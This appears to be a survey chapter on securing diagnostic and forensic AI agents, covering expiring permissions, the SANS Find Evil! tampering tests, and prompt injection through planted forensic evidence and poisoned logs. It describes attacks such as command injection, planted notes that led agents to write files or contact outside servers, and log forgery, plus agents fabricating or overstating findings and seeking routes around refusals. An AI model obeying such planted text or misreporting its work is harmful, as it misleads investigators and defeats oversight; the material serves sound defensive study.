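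The memory dump also needs planning because it pauses the process. If the process uses 8 GB of memory and copying takes one second per gigabyte, the pause lasts eight seconds. At 50 requests a second, 400 will reach the pod in that time. If the checkout service resends any request that waits more than two seconds, it will resend the 300 that arrive in the first six seconds, adding to the repeated requests that the agent is investigating. An engineer should therefore take the pod out of traffic first. The agent should receive an analysis of the memory with the secrets removed, since the full dump could contain the keys that the policy withholds.

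AC4A could express much of this policy, because applications can define their own actions. The company could create separate actions for capturing a dump and changing the log level, so neither had to count as a "read" or a "write". SEAGENT's path rules could then stop the agent from getting another agent to do what it isn't allowed to do itself.

### Grants that expire

The permission for a memory dump should name the pod, allow one dump and expire after perhaps ten minutes even if the agent hasn't used it. AC4A's permissions, however, last until somebody removes them. Sharma and Grossman warn that if a user lets an agent edit one calendar event, the agent could later use the same permission to delete another event on that day. MiniScope's option to allow an operation once is closer to what an investigation needs.

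*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from maintaining least privilege over a permission's lifetime. A system can check every call correctly while the agent keeps permissions it no longer needs.

An expiry date may also restrict the agent less than it appears to. If an older permission covers every pod, the agent can still take dumps of one pod after the specific permission for that pod expires. When permission to change the log level expires, the level stays where the agent left it. The service should restore the old level automatically, since the agent may no longer be able to.

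An approval can become outdated before it expires. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) warns that a system may permit a call after the evidence for it has gone stale. For instance, if a pod restarts after an engineer approves a memory dump, the memory they wanted is gone.

### When nobody knows what the agent will need

Permissions can be hard to set in advance for an agent that doesn't yet know what is wrong. Some requests make the necessary permissions obvious. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent asked to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, needs write access to one comment box and nothing else. It is much harder to tell which permissions an agent needs to find out why payments are slow, because the cause could be in the database, the network or another company's service.

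This is a good objection to listing every resource in advance, but a weaker one to limits on effects. The company can decide, without knowing what will fail, that the agent may read telemetry from any service, may request a memory dump from any pod and may never read a secret. CapScope similarly sets an upper limit on an agent's authority before the agent sees any project files or tool output, so malicious text in them can't influence that limit. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* also proposes prohibiting certain combinations of permissions. For example, a company might never let an agent both read customer data and send messages outside the company during the same investigation.

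Engineers should probably set these limits themselves. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and granted others that were unnecessary or sensitive. Agents also tend to use more privileges than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests in which 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have worked.

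Within those limits, the agent can request more access as it follows the evidence. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule updates needed approval. The share would probably be higher during a diagnosis, where each clue may lead to a different service. Broad permission to read telemetry would reduce these requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrong refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents. For a diagnostic agent, it would also be useful to measure how often a refusal caused it to miss the fault.

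After a refusal, Progent's default message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. That may be fine for office work, but it could encourage a diagnostic agent to look for a way around the restriction. The agent should instead record what it couldn't check. AC4A already calculates which permission was missing, so the report on the payment service could state that the agent had no access to the database's connection metrics. Before deciding whether to raise the limit, an engineer would then know that nobody had tested the connection theory.

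## Find Evil!: forensic agents tested against tampering

An agent that examines a copy of a seized disk needs fewer permissions than one that investigates a live payment service. In 2026 the training organisation SANS had working investigators try to make such agents alter the evidence, to test how well the agents stayed within their permissions.

### Protocol SIFT

SANS distributes the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of more than 200 forensic programs. SANS's experimental Protocol SIFT connects those programs to an AI agent, Claude Code. Its creator, SANS chief AI officer Rob Lee, describes it in *Introducing Protocol SIFT*. For example, an investigator might ask whether a copy of a computer's memory contains hidden processes. The agent then runs one program that reads the operating system's list of processes and another that searches all of memory for traces of them. A process found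 only by the search may be hidden.

Lee's main safeguard against invented evidence is to have the model choose which programs to run and interpret their output, but not read raw disk data and summarise it directly. *Chances and Challenges of the Model Context Protocol in Digital Forensics* (Hilgert, Jakobs and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a scale, called the inference constraint level, for how much a tool limits what the model has to infer. If an investigator asks which groups a user account belongs to, a tool at the low end returns part of the Windows registry as text, and the model has to work out the answer. A tool at the high end works out the answer with ordinary code, which testers can check without a model.

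When SANS Institute (2026) launched the competition, it admitted that Protocol SIFT "hallucinates more than the team would like". The evidence also seems to have had little protection. VERDICT's *Architecture*, which documents a competition entry, describes Protocol SIFT's gateway as a pass-through to the command line. VERDICT's developer was promoting a rival design, but the competition brief, Mentra Talent Events' *FIND EVIL!*, also urged entrants to replace the general command tool with specific functions.

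### Three rounds of judging

Find Evil! ran from 15 April to 15 June 2026. Teams had to extend Protocol SIFT into an agent that could investigate alone, correct its own errors and trace every finding to a particular piece of evidence. According to SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone*, teams submitted 291 entries, of which 123 met the requirements. Ninety practising incident responders judged them in three rounds:

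1. They ran the entries on case data and produced 1,775 evaluations, or about 14 per entry.
2. They tried to make the agents alter the systems under investigation.
3. They reran the entries on evidence that the teams had never seen, and traced findings back to the raw data. Claims they couldn't regenerate did not count.

The attacks in the second round included path traversal and command injection. In path traversal, the attacker supplies a file name that leads out of the permitted folder. In command injection, the attacker hides a command inside an ordinary argument, for example by adding a semicolon and a delete command to a file name. VERDICT guards against command injection by passing the whole file name to the forensic program as one argument. No command shell interprets the file name, so the delete command remains part of it and doesn't run.

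The brief also required any team that protected the evidence only with instructions to document what happened when the model ignored them. Vendors rarely publish this information.

SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) reports that almost every entry blocked the judges' attempts at tampering. It doesn't give the number of attempts or describe how the few successful ones worked.

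### How Mulder protects the evidence

Caleb Evans, an AI engineer with no background in security, built the winning entry, Mulder. Evans's documentation, *mulder* (2026), describes five phases in which the agent catalogues the evidence, runs forensic programs and indexes their output, compares the computers involved, argues against its own account of what happened, and writes a report.

Mulder can run in a container, an isolated environment for software. Evans instructs users to attach the evidence folder to the container as read-only, which makes the operating system block any writes to it. Mulder writes its databases, log and reports to a separate folder.

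The same instructions start the container in "privileged" mode, which gives it nearly all the powers of the machine's administrator. A program with administrator rights inside such a container can usually make a read-only folder writable again. The read-only mount protects well against accidents, but it might not stop an agent that has a command line and tries to get past it.

Mulder's agent has no command line. Evans disabled every tool built into Claude Code, including the ones that run commands, edit files and search the web. The agent can use only Mulder's own 140-plus operations, each of which accepts only certain kinds of argument. The developer has already fixed what each operation can do, so there is no need to decide whether a command such as `find` is safe, but the developer does have to get every operation right.

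Mulder also checks where findings come from. Each time the agent uses a tool, Mulder's server logs an identifier for the call and a hash of the output. A finding has to cite at least one of these identifiers, and the server rejects identifiers that don't exist. Evans says this makes findings with fabricated citations "structurally impossible to submit". That is probably true of invented identifiers, but the agent can still cite a real call that has nothing to do with its claim.

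Evans calls the log append-only, and the agent has no tool for editing it. But the log is an ordinary file in a writable folder, so anyone else with access to that folder could change it.

### Hash chains and signing keys

Some other entries made such changes detectable by linking the log entries in a hash chain. Let rᵢ be the text of entry i and H a hash function. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

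hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If somebody edits entry 40 of a 100-entry log, the entry no longer matches its stored hash, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 41. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every hash from entry 40 to the end. A computer can do that in an instant, so a hash chain offers little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole file.

A hash chain also can't show that its end is missing. If somebody deletes the last ten entries, the remaining entries still match. Vinay Vobbili found this flaw in *witness*, the tool he built to replace his competition entry. He fixed it by recording the chain's state in each issued report, so that a shortened log no longer matches the report. VERDICT's final record serves the same purpose by including the number of entries in the log and the last hash.

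One judge praised an entry for keeping its HMAC key away from the agent, concluding that the agent "physically cannot forge a verdict". An HMAC is a short code calculated from a message and a secret key, and keeping the key secret can prevent a forger from producing a new record that looks genuine. Whether the judge's conclusion holds depends on what the service holding the key will sign. If it signs whatever the agent submits, the agent can get a false verdict signed without seeing the key, which would make the service a confused deputy.

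The same secret key creates and checks an HMAC, so a defence expert given the key to check the record could also forge one. VERDICT instead uses signatures made with a private key and checked with a public key. By default, the private key is stored in a file in the user's home directory. VERDICT's own servers offer no command line, and an automated test confirms this. It would be sensible to also confirm that Claude Code's built-in command line is off, because an agent might use it to read the private key and could then sign anything.

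VERDICT's *Cryptographic Chain of Custody* explains that its software checks the signature against a public key stored in the record itself. A forger could therefore rewrite the log, sign it with a new private key and insert the matching public key, and the signature would be valid. The person checking could detect the forgery only if they had obtained the right public key some other way. VERDICT also supports Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an identity and lists it in a public log.

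### One finding, from tool output to report

Vobbili tests *witness* with a false claim about a clean computer from a SANS training case. The claim is that svchost.exe, a standard Windows process, was contacting an attacker's server at 172.16.4.10, outside the company.

The claim starts from real evidence, a connection from svchost.exe to that address. It was listed by netscan, a program that reads a copy of the computer's memory and lists its network connections. The table follows the claim through checks drawn from Mulder, VERDICT and *witness*. For the checks Vobbili didn't run, it gives the results they should produce, given that the connection is real.

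| Check | What passing it establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of the memory copy matches the stored one | The agent read the copy that investigators had stored | Pass |
| The log contains the cited netscan call | Somebody ran the tool | Pass |
| Running netscan again gives the same output | The output came from this evidence and this program | Pass |
| The process, address and port match the output | The agent quoted the output correctly | Pass |
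| The address is on the public internet | The claim survives one test that could refute it | Fail |

The last check fails because addresses beginning 172.16 are reserved for private networks. The computer was connecting to the company's own proxy, which passes web traffic on to the internet. Mulder's citation check alone would have accepted the claim, although a later phase, in which Mulder argues against its own account, might have caught the error. A hash chain and a signature would not have exposed the false finding, because they only detect changes made after it was recorded.

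In *witness*, each type of finding comes with a list of evidence that would refute it, and ordinary code looks for that evidence. If nobody has run the tool that could settle a claim, *witness* does not accept the claim and reports which tool to run. This is safer than assuming the tool would have found nothing, but it can catch only the kinds of error that somebody anticipated.

*witness* also rejects some true claims. Vobbili's competition entry had correctly reported a web domain as the attacker's server. But in the exported evidence, the domain appeared only in loose text recovered from memory, and nothing connected it to a program that had run, so *witness* rejects the claim. By the definition used for the payment incident, the earlier report was still a fabrication.

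The investigators' own tools can mislead an agent too. On the clean computer, Vobbili found a driver that looked like a rootkit, a type of malware that hides itself. It belonged to the software the investigators had used to copy the computer's memory. A written record of the traces the tool left, of the kind examiners already keep, would have explained the driver immediately.

The agent can also overstate its findings when it writes the report. An early version of *mulder*'s documentation quotes the agent's notes on a NIST practice case about an employee who steals data. The browser records contained searches for anti-forensic tools and ways to burn a CD, which the agent called "deliberate, premeditated data theft". The records show that someone made the searches, but not who or why. The conclusion fits the story in this invented case, but a real employee might have shared the computer or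 been researching security for work.

Vobbili avoids this by having software assemble the report from accepted findings. The software rereads every value from the stored evidence as it prints, and doesn't issue the report if any value has changed. But investigators get no connected account of what happened, which is much of what they want from a report.

### What the results measure

SANS quotes a judge who ran Mulder on his own test disk and found that it identified 119 of 143 signs of compromise, or 83%. This is some of the most useful evidence from the competition because the developer had no control over the disk. But it was one run on one disk, and in his comment the judge doesn't say how many false findings Mulder also reported, or whether it had to get the details right or only find something relevant.

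Evans tested a later version of Mulder on the NIST case, which has a published answer key with 20 facts. He ran each model three times and reported the median.

| Model | Stated the exact fact | Found at least related evidence | Made a claim the key contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 95% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 90% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 75% | 20% |

With the best model, Mulder found evidence related to 19 of the 20 facts but stated only nine exactly. An investigator who needs the serial number of a USB stick would have to go back to the evidence to find it.

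The three models varied greatly in accuracy, even though they had the same evidence, prompts, tools and citation checks. Evans left out several other models that did even worse. The safeguards therefore can't be what makes Mulder accurate, and they didn't stop any of the three models from making claims that the answer key contradicts. Newer models may well do better with the same safeguards.

The fifth-placed entry, Protocol SIFT++, refused 14 out of 14 attempts to alter evidence, and the hash of the evidence stayed the same. If each attempt had an independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of 14 refusals would be:

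(1 − p)¹⁴

If each attempt had a 19% chance of succeeding, all 14 would still fail about 5% of the time, so the result alone can't rule out a success rate of nearly one in five. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats attacks as random draws. A safeguard usually blocks a given attack every time or never, so it matters more whether the 14 attempts took different routes, and SANS doesn't list them.

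Protocol SIFT++ also scored perfectly on a case called M57, but that case has a public answer key, which may have been in the model's training data. The third round of judging is less exposed to this problem because it used evidence that was new to the teams.

### Running an investigation again

The repeatability that the third ACPO principle requires is much easier to achieve for an agent's tools than for its model.

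VERDICT reruns the tool call behind each finding and lowers its confidence in the finding if the output has changed. *witness* can rebuild an entire case from the saved tool output, including the claims it refused, and produce an identical report. Both methods repeat what the agent has already done, so they can't show whether it would choose the same tools or reach the same conclusions if it started again.

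In each of three runs with Claude Opus 4.6, Mulder got 45% to 50% of the facts exactly right, though not necessarily the same facts. The number of tool calls can vary much more. SANS describes a Mulder investigation of 11 computers and 120 GB of data that took 773 tool calls, while Evans describes one of the same size that took 1,508. Different versions of Mulder may account for some of the difference.

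Protocol SIFT++ initially confirmed a rootkit, but when a judge reproduced the investigation, the agent concluded that the apparent rootkit came from a misreading of program symbols, the labels that identify parts of a program in memory. SANS presents this as an impressive example of self-correction, and it is, but an investigator who had run the agent only once would have been left with the original finding.

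SANS says that judges particularly rewarded agents that withdrew their own findings. The brief also required each team's demonstration video to include a self-correction, so teams had a strong incentive to produce one. A retraction a judge obtained independently is better evidence than one in the team's own video.

### Is the problem solved?

SANS calls the competition a "solved-problem milestone". It argues that the question has moved from whether an agent will fabricate evidence to how deeply it can investigate, because nearly every serious entry had read-only evidence, restricted tools and findings tied to real artefacts. In its press release, SANS says fabrication was "effectively ruled out".

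This treats altering evidence and reporting false findings as one problem. The competition provides reasonable evidence that developers can stop an agent from altering a disk image, at least under the attacks the judges tried. Even so, the FindEvil team, which placed fourth, had to fix two flaws in its own safeguards during development. The evidence on false findings is much less encouraging, because in Evans's own tests the winner made claims that the answer key contradicts.

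SANS Institute is far more cautious about Protocol SIFT itself, stating that it "is not validated for forensic soundness or evidentiary reliability" and is not admissible in court. Lee's article, however, has a subtitle promising "court-admissible evidence". The SANS statement covers the original system and not the winning entries, some of which replaced that system's weakest parts. But SANS also says that any tool meant for court needs formal validation and peer scrutiny, and a two-month competition does not replace either.

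VERDICT's developer argues that its records could meet US Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14). That rule lets a qualified person certify copied data, normally by comparing hashes, so that no witness has to authenticate it in court. Even if a court agreed, the certification would establish only that the data was an exact copy. VERDICT's documentation says that its cryptography can't show whether a finding is true.

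Independent evidence is scarce. The judges came closest to providing it, but SANS recruited them, chose which comments to publish and has an interest in the success of a system it created. The other figures for the winning entries come mainly from their developers.

Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, tested a related idea outside the competition. They gave every row of a phone's databases an identifier and had a model extract names, addresses and other details, each linked to its row. Of 42 extracted items, 40 were correct. They also report that the system found 100% of the relevant evidence, but they calculated this by assuming it had missed nothing.

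The paper's worked example shows why a link to the source isn't enough. The model reported an email address with the highest possible confidence score, but the address in the database row has two more letters. This may be only a misprint in the paper, but detecting such a difference requires comparing the addresses as well as checking that the row exists.

A person could make that comparison before a finding enters the report. In a similar forensic platform from AppliedIR, findings remain drafts until a human approves them. To check a finding properly, the approver needs to see the original tool output beside the claim, any test that could have refuted the claim, and whether anyone ran that test.

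## Evidence planted to mislead a read-only investigator

Tool output can match the evidence exactly and still mislead the approver, because the suspect may have written the evidence. A suspect who expects an AI to examine a disk can leave text on it to influence the AI. A write blocker preserves that text like any other data, so the hashes still match.

In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) point out that digital forensics is unusually exposed to this kind of attack because the suspect often controlled most of the material and the examiner has to read it closely.

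### Three readers of the same disk

Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three readers of evidence: forensic tools that follow fixed rules, the human examiner, and the language model. They use the term "perception gap" for a difference in what these readers perceive. For example, an examiner who opens a document can't see white text on a white page, but a program that extracts the text passes the words to the model. If the words are part of a photograph, the examiner can read them, but a text-only model never receives them.

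The gaps depend on the software. An examiner who reads the extracted text would also see the white words, so each laboratory has to find the gaps in its own setup.

### What the model is allowed to do

A model can hold one of four roles in an investigation, in order of increasing autonomy:

1. It translates the examiner's requests into commands for forensic tools.
2. It sorts and summarises large collections, such as chat logs.
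3. It interprets the content, for example by reconstructing a timeline.
4. It plans and carries out an investigation with little supervision.

The model's privileges matter more than its role. If the model is read-only, planted text can corrupt only its conclusions, but if it can write files, run programs or use the network, the text can also lead it to take actions on the examiner's computer.

### Three demonstrations

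Breitinger and colleagues built disk images containing invented evidence and planted notes, which they did not try to hide. An agent examined the images with the forensic program Autopsy, through a connection that provided 18 read-only tools. For two of the demonstrations, they also gave the agent a tool for writing files or fetching web pages.

| Outcome | Privilege the agent needed | Models misled | Would read-only access have prevented it? |
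|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reported that the case contained no rhinoceros pictures, although it contained two | Reading only | gemma-4-12b, gemma-4-26b, ministral-3-8B | No |
| The agent wrote a file to the examiner's workstation that called the disk image unreliable | Writing files | gemma-4-12b, gemma-4-26b, qwen3.8-27b, gpt-oss-20b | Yes |
| The agent contacted an outside server, which could alert the suspect | Network access | gemma-4-12b, gemma-4-26b, qwen3.8-27b, gpt-oss-20b | Yes, if it rules out network requests |

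A tool that fetches web pages is not read-only in this investigation, even though fetching a page changes nothing on the examiner's computer. The request could reveal that somebody is examining the disk, and the suspect could then destroy evidence elsewhere.

The model considered that the note might be an attack, then sent the request to the server anyway. A safeguard that relied on the model noticing the attack would have failed. The examiner's approval might not have helped much either, because although the software asked for approval of each tool call by default, it let the examiner allow every tool with one click.

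In the rhinoceros case, the agent cited a planted note that gave the animals a different identity. A system that only ties findings to tool calls would have accepted the answer, because the agent had read the note.

The connection to Autopsy returned every file as text, so the model couldn't view the photographs that contradicted the note. Breitinger and colleagues tested one mitigation, a tool that gave the model access to the images. It worked for only one of the two models they tried, gemma-4-12b, which reversed its answer and cited the contradiction between the note and the pictures. Still, the result shows that an agent may need more observation privileges, not fewer, to resist a false claim.

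These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would work. Each was a single live run with gemma-4-12b, a small model run on a local computer, and the results for other models come from less formal testing. Many attempts failed because the agent never opened the planted note, and larger models were harder to mislead. Breitinger and colleagues did not test commercial forensic products, which might resist better. But a suspect could buy a copy of one and practise on it, since every customer gets the same built-in prompts.

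### Planted instructions and false claims

Planted evidence can contain instructions to the model, such as to leave a file out of the report, or false claims, such as a false location stored with a photograph. The same words can be read as either. An examiner would probably treat a note that a file is irrelevant as a claim to check, but a model might treat it as an order to ignore the file.

The distinction matters because many defences against prompt injection look for instructions, and a false claim may not contain one. Detectors have trouble even with instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that they flagged about a fifth of harmless tool outputs, and that some caught most attacks on one benchmark but missed most on another. Attackers are already trying to manipulate AI detection. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March the company found scripts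 on its platform containing text meant to do this.

### Manipulated telemetry

Operations agents face a similar problem. When a customer's request fails, the payment service may log part of what the customer sent.

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider with no special access could exploit this. They planted false explanations of a fault, each with a harmful repair, in the telemetry of three test applications. Across 180 trials with two agent designs, the agents chose the harmful repair 90% of the time (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1).

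Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard prompt injections in the setup that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in more than half of the runs. Planting a plausible diagnosis was much more effective than openly trying to take over the agent.

Read-only access would have stopped these agents from making the harmful repair, but not from recommending it to an engineer. The agents often added accurate details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of a web server. An engineer who checked only those details would find them correct and might approve the repair.

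In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave eight models tools that recorded commands without running them. When the models had permission to fix problems, they issued the planted command in 0% to 86.2% of trials, depending on the model. When told to investigate but not fix anything, most models almost never issued it, but Llama 3.3 70B did in 30.0% of trials. An agent with only read-only tools couldn't have carried out the command.

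Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, and it detected the attack in 71.9% of trials. But it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials, so resisting the planted command did not make it safe to give the model tools that could run such commands.

Even a model with no tools can produce a misleading report. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini summarise logs of simulated attacks. Under the most effective manipulation, the model accepted the planted text, omitted the attack or played it down in 96% of its summaries. Limiting the model to fixed forms of answer reduced that share to 38%. Few of the misleading summaries explicitly called the attack harmless, so software that searched for that verdict would have missed most of them. Current models may do better than GPT-4o-mini.

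### False evidence without instructions

The explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted also recommended a repair, so they did more than make false claims. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) was a cleaner test, using agents that look for security flaws. It altered some of the responses the agents received, without adding instructions, and compared these runs with matching unaltered ones. The 450 runs covered five models, including GPT-5.5.

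In one task, the agents got a false response every time they made the usual requests. They took a median of 14 extra actions, but none of the models produced a properly supported finding. In another task, only one response was false, and the agents could get the true evidence by repeating the request. They obtained that evidence in 45 of 75 altered runs and reported it with proper support in 44 of those. Success depended on whether the agents reached unaltered evidence, and extra activity alone was not enough to reach it.

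In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) added misleading clues, some with instructions and some without, to security puzzles. Agents that still solved a puzzle typically needed about 20 more turns. The effect on success ranged from none to failure on puzzles the model had previously solved. Golinelli and colleagues suggest that a forged log entry marking a problem as fixed could similarly end a real investigation, even if it didn't tell the agent to stop.

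False leads may work because agents settle on a cause too early. In *SREGym* (2026), a test on live cloud faults, every agent took the first plausible anomaly to be the fault, even when it was unrelated. Some then found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit their first diagnosis. An attacker may therefore only need to make sure the agent sees a plausible anomaly first.

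### Code reviewers that were hard to mislead

Planted claims don't always mislead models. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and added comments falsely claiming, for example, that a security team had approved the code. The share of flaws each model found changed by no more than about five percentage points in either direction, and no change was statistically significant. The study could have missed a small effect, but an effect as large as the one in the telemetry experiments would have been obvious.

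The most likely explanation is that the models could check the comments against the code, whereas the model in the rhinoceros case had the note but not the photographs. This would also explain why removing the comments was a poor defence, since it lowered one model's detection rate from 93% to 89%. Giving the models the results of a conventional code scanner worked better, raising detection to 96.9% across the four models tested.

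Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not revise them when they failed. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that an attacker who kept revising the arguments for a dangerous change could get AI reviewers to accept code they had first rejected. One reviewer kept rejecting the change through ten revisions because it flagged the same risky function call every time. AI code reviewers can therefore be persuaded, but direct evidence of a flaw can outweigh the persuasion.

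### Evidence the suspect could not write

A second source is useful only if the attacker can't influence it in the same way. Suppose an outsider plants a false message about a shortage of database connections in the payment service's log. A dashboard that counts such messages would appear to confirm the shortage, because it would be counting the planted text. The database's own count of open connections would be a better check. Similarly, investigators examining a seized disk could compare the suspect's files with records held by a bank or phone company.

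*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) describes signed and append-only logs as ways to authenticate records, but authenticating a false message doesn't make it true.

Pasquini and colleagues instead gave the agents logs in which neutral labels replaced any text that outsiders could supply. This stopped every attack they had tried, and the agents did their ordinary work about as well as before. The defence depends on finding every field that an outsider can fill, and it may fail on records without a regular structure. Engineers can still read the original logs.

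This suits outages better than criminal investigations, because a customer's text rarely explains why payments are slow, while an intruder's text or a suspect's files may be what the investigator needs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating what the cloud provider recorded itself from what the client supplied. The model can read the client's text only in a shortened and clearly marked form, and the software that links events never uses the raw text. An agent could then be required to support any finding that clears a suspect with at least one record the suspect couldn't have written.

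### Checking the original item

A person who checks a finding against the original evidence can still miss planted text if the model received text that is hidden on the displayed page. To catch it, the person needs to see both the page as displayed and the text the model received. Ordinary software could compare the two and flag any differences.

It is harder to check a finding that something is absent. Suppose an agent sets aside 1,000 pictures as irrelevant, including two that matter, and an examiner opens 50 of them at random. The chance of finding at least one of the two is:

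1 − (950/1,000 × 949/999) ≈ 10%

The examiner would do better to start with the items the agent excluded because of something written in the evidence. In the rhinoceros case, the agent's answer named the note and both photographs, so an examiner following this rule would have gone straight to the mistake.

Anyone who finds a planted record also needs to know which conclusions relied on it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a diagnostic process divided into four logged stages, which engineers can rerun from the stage that went wrong. After removing a planted record, they could repeat only the affected part of the diagnosis.

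## Diagnosis that needs an experiment

Even untampered records may not show what caused a fault. Two things can occur together because one causes the other or because something else causes both, and an investigator who can only observe may be unable to tell which. This limitation is probably the best argument against keeping diagnostic agents read-only.

### A configuration that looks harmful

Suppose the payment service runs on 200 servers, half of them busy. The engineers hope a new configuration will help with heavy load, so they install it mainly on the busy ones. A week later, a diagnostic agent counts the slow servers across all 200.

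| Servers | New configuration | Old configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 24 of 80 slow (30%) | 8 of 20 slow (40%) |
| Quiet | 1 of 20 slow (5%) | 8 of 80 slow (10%) |
| All | 25 of 100 slow (25%) | 16 of 100 slow (16%) |

The new configuration did better on both busy and quiet servers. It looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of the servers that have it are busy, and busy servers are slow more often anyway. An agent that read only that row would blame the new configuration and recommend removing it.

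The 25% is an observational probability, P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y among the cases where X happened to be true. To decide whether to remove the configuration, the engineers need the interventional probability, P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if somebody made X true in every case. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

If load is the only thing that affected both the choice of servers and their speed, the agent can calculate this probability from the table. It averages the rates for busy and quiet servers, giving each half the weight because each group contains half the servers:

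P(slow | do(new)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

P(slow | do(old)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

Removing the new configuration would therefore raise the expected number of slow servers from 41 to 50, while installing it everywhere would lower the number to 35.

The agent can work this out without changing anything, but only because the telemetry records each server's load. If the engineers had also favoured servers with ageing disks, and nobody had recorded which servers those were, the agent's answer could be wrong and the data wouldn't show it. If they had put the new configuration on every busy server and no quiet one, the agent could not have compared the two configurations under similar load. Assigning the configuration at random would solve both problems, but somebody would have to change the servers.

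### Repair without diagnosis

An agent that can run experiments may still fail to diagnose a fault. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) let seven language models experiment freely on faulty systems in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, and found that the models often repaired a system without identifying what was wrong with it.

The systems were simulated gene networks with invented names, so the models couldn't rely on remembered biology. Each had three external signals, three outputs that the agent could read, and 20 genes that raised or lowered one another's activity. A single hidden fault (a gene stuck high or low, or a signal stuck on) pushed at least one output out of its healthy range.

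The agent could run up to 31 experiments, in which it could increase, decrease or block genes and switch on signals. It then named the fault and proposed a repair. It had to commit to its diagnosis before testing any repair, because otherwise it could have tried repairs until one worked and blamed whichever gene it had changed.

The table gives the scores on 20 systems of medium difficulty. A diagnosis earned half marks if it named the right component but the wrong kind of fault.

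| Model | Diagnosis score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| No intervention | – | 15% |

Doing nothing scored 15% because three systems were so close to the healthy range that random noise could move them into it. GPT-4o's repairs were no better than doing nothing, and the gap between its two scores could easily be chance. The gaps for the Claude models, Qwen and DeepSeek are too large to be easily explained by chance.

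These repairs were possible because a fault in one gene affects the outputs through other genes. Changing a gene further along the path can cancel the effect while the faulty gene stays stuck. Similarly, adding servers can hide a slow piece of code.

Agents do this on live cloud systems too. In *SREGym*, agents that had submitted a wrong diagnosis still repaired the fault 22% to 62% of the time, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct one. Some had matched a familiar symptom to a familiar repair. Others saw that their first repair had failed and revised their theory, so they may have understood the fault by the end. One agent averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one, and on a production system those extra attempts would be changes based on a mistake.

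### Where the reasoning failed

Gogleva and colleagues used 60 systems, across three levels of difficulty, in which they could simulate every possible fault and experiment. This let them check what an agent could have learned. In 46 of the systems, more than one fault fitted the initial readings, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't have identified the cause from those readings alone. Experiments could identify it in all but seven of those 46.

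The agents made poor use of the opportunity, however. They named the right fault in 30% of sessions where experiments could resolve the ambiguity, compared with 31% of sessions with no ambiguity. Running more experiments didn't help either, as each model did about as well in its shorter sessions as in its longer ones.

The agents also usually had the relevant result. In 91% of sessions where an experiment could separate the true fault from a rival, they ran at least one such experiment, and they typically ran many more experiments afterward. In one session, the agent suspected gene G008 and altered it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than G008, though none was decisive. The agent ran 14 more experiments and still blamed G008. After committing to that diagnosis, it ran a test that should have given a reading of 0.79 if the diagnosis was right. The reading was 0.60, but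 the agent's repair still worked.

To find out what was going wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models records of finished investigations and asked which of two faults was present. When the record included what each fault predicted for every experiment, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Without those predictions, they were right 51% to 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models could find and interpret the decisive result, but they struggled to predict what each fault would produce in an experiment.

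The models had to answer within 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to reason through a network of 20 genes, and several stronger models have since appeared. The exact scores may therefore be a poor guide to how current agents perform. Calculating the predictions with ordinary software is still a sensible remedy wherever a good simulation of the system exists.

When two faults would produce almost the same reading, the models recognised that the result was inconclusive only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked the fault whose predicted reading was numerically closer to the result.

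Agents that had pushed the true cause both up and down diagnosed it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% for those that had tested it in only one direction. But an agent that already suspects the right gene may be more likely to test it thoroughly, as Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge. The 71% is therefore another observational probability, and it doesn't establish that two-way testing improves diagnosis. To measure the effect of two-way testing, researchers would have to require it of some agents, chosen at random.

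### What a frozen cluster can answer

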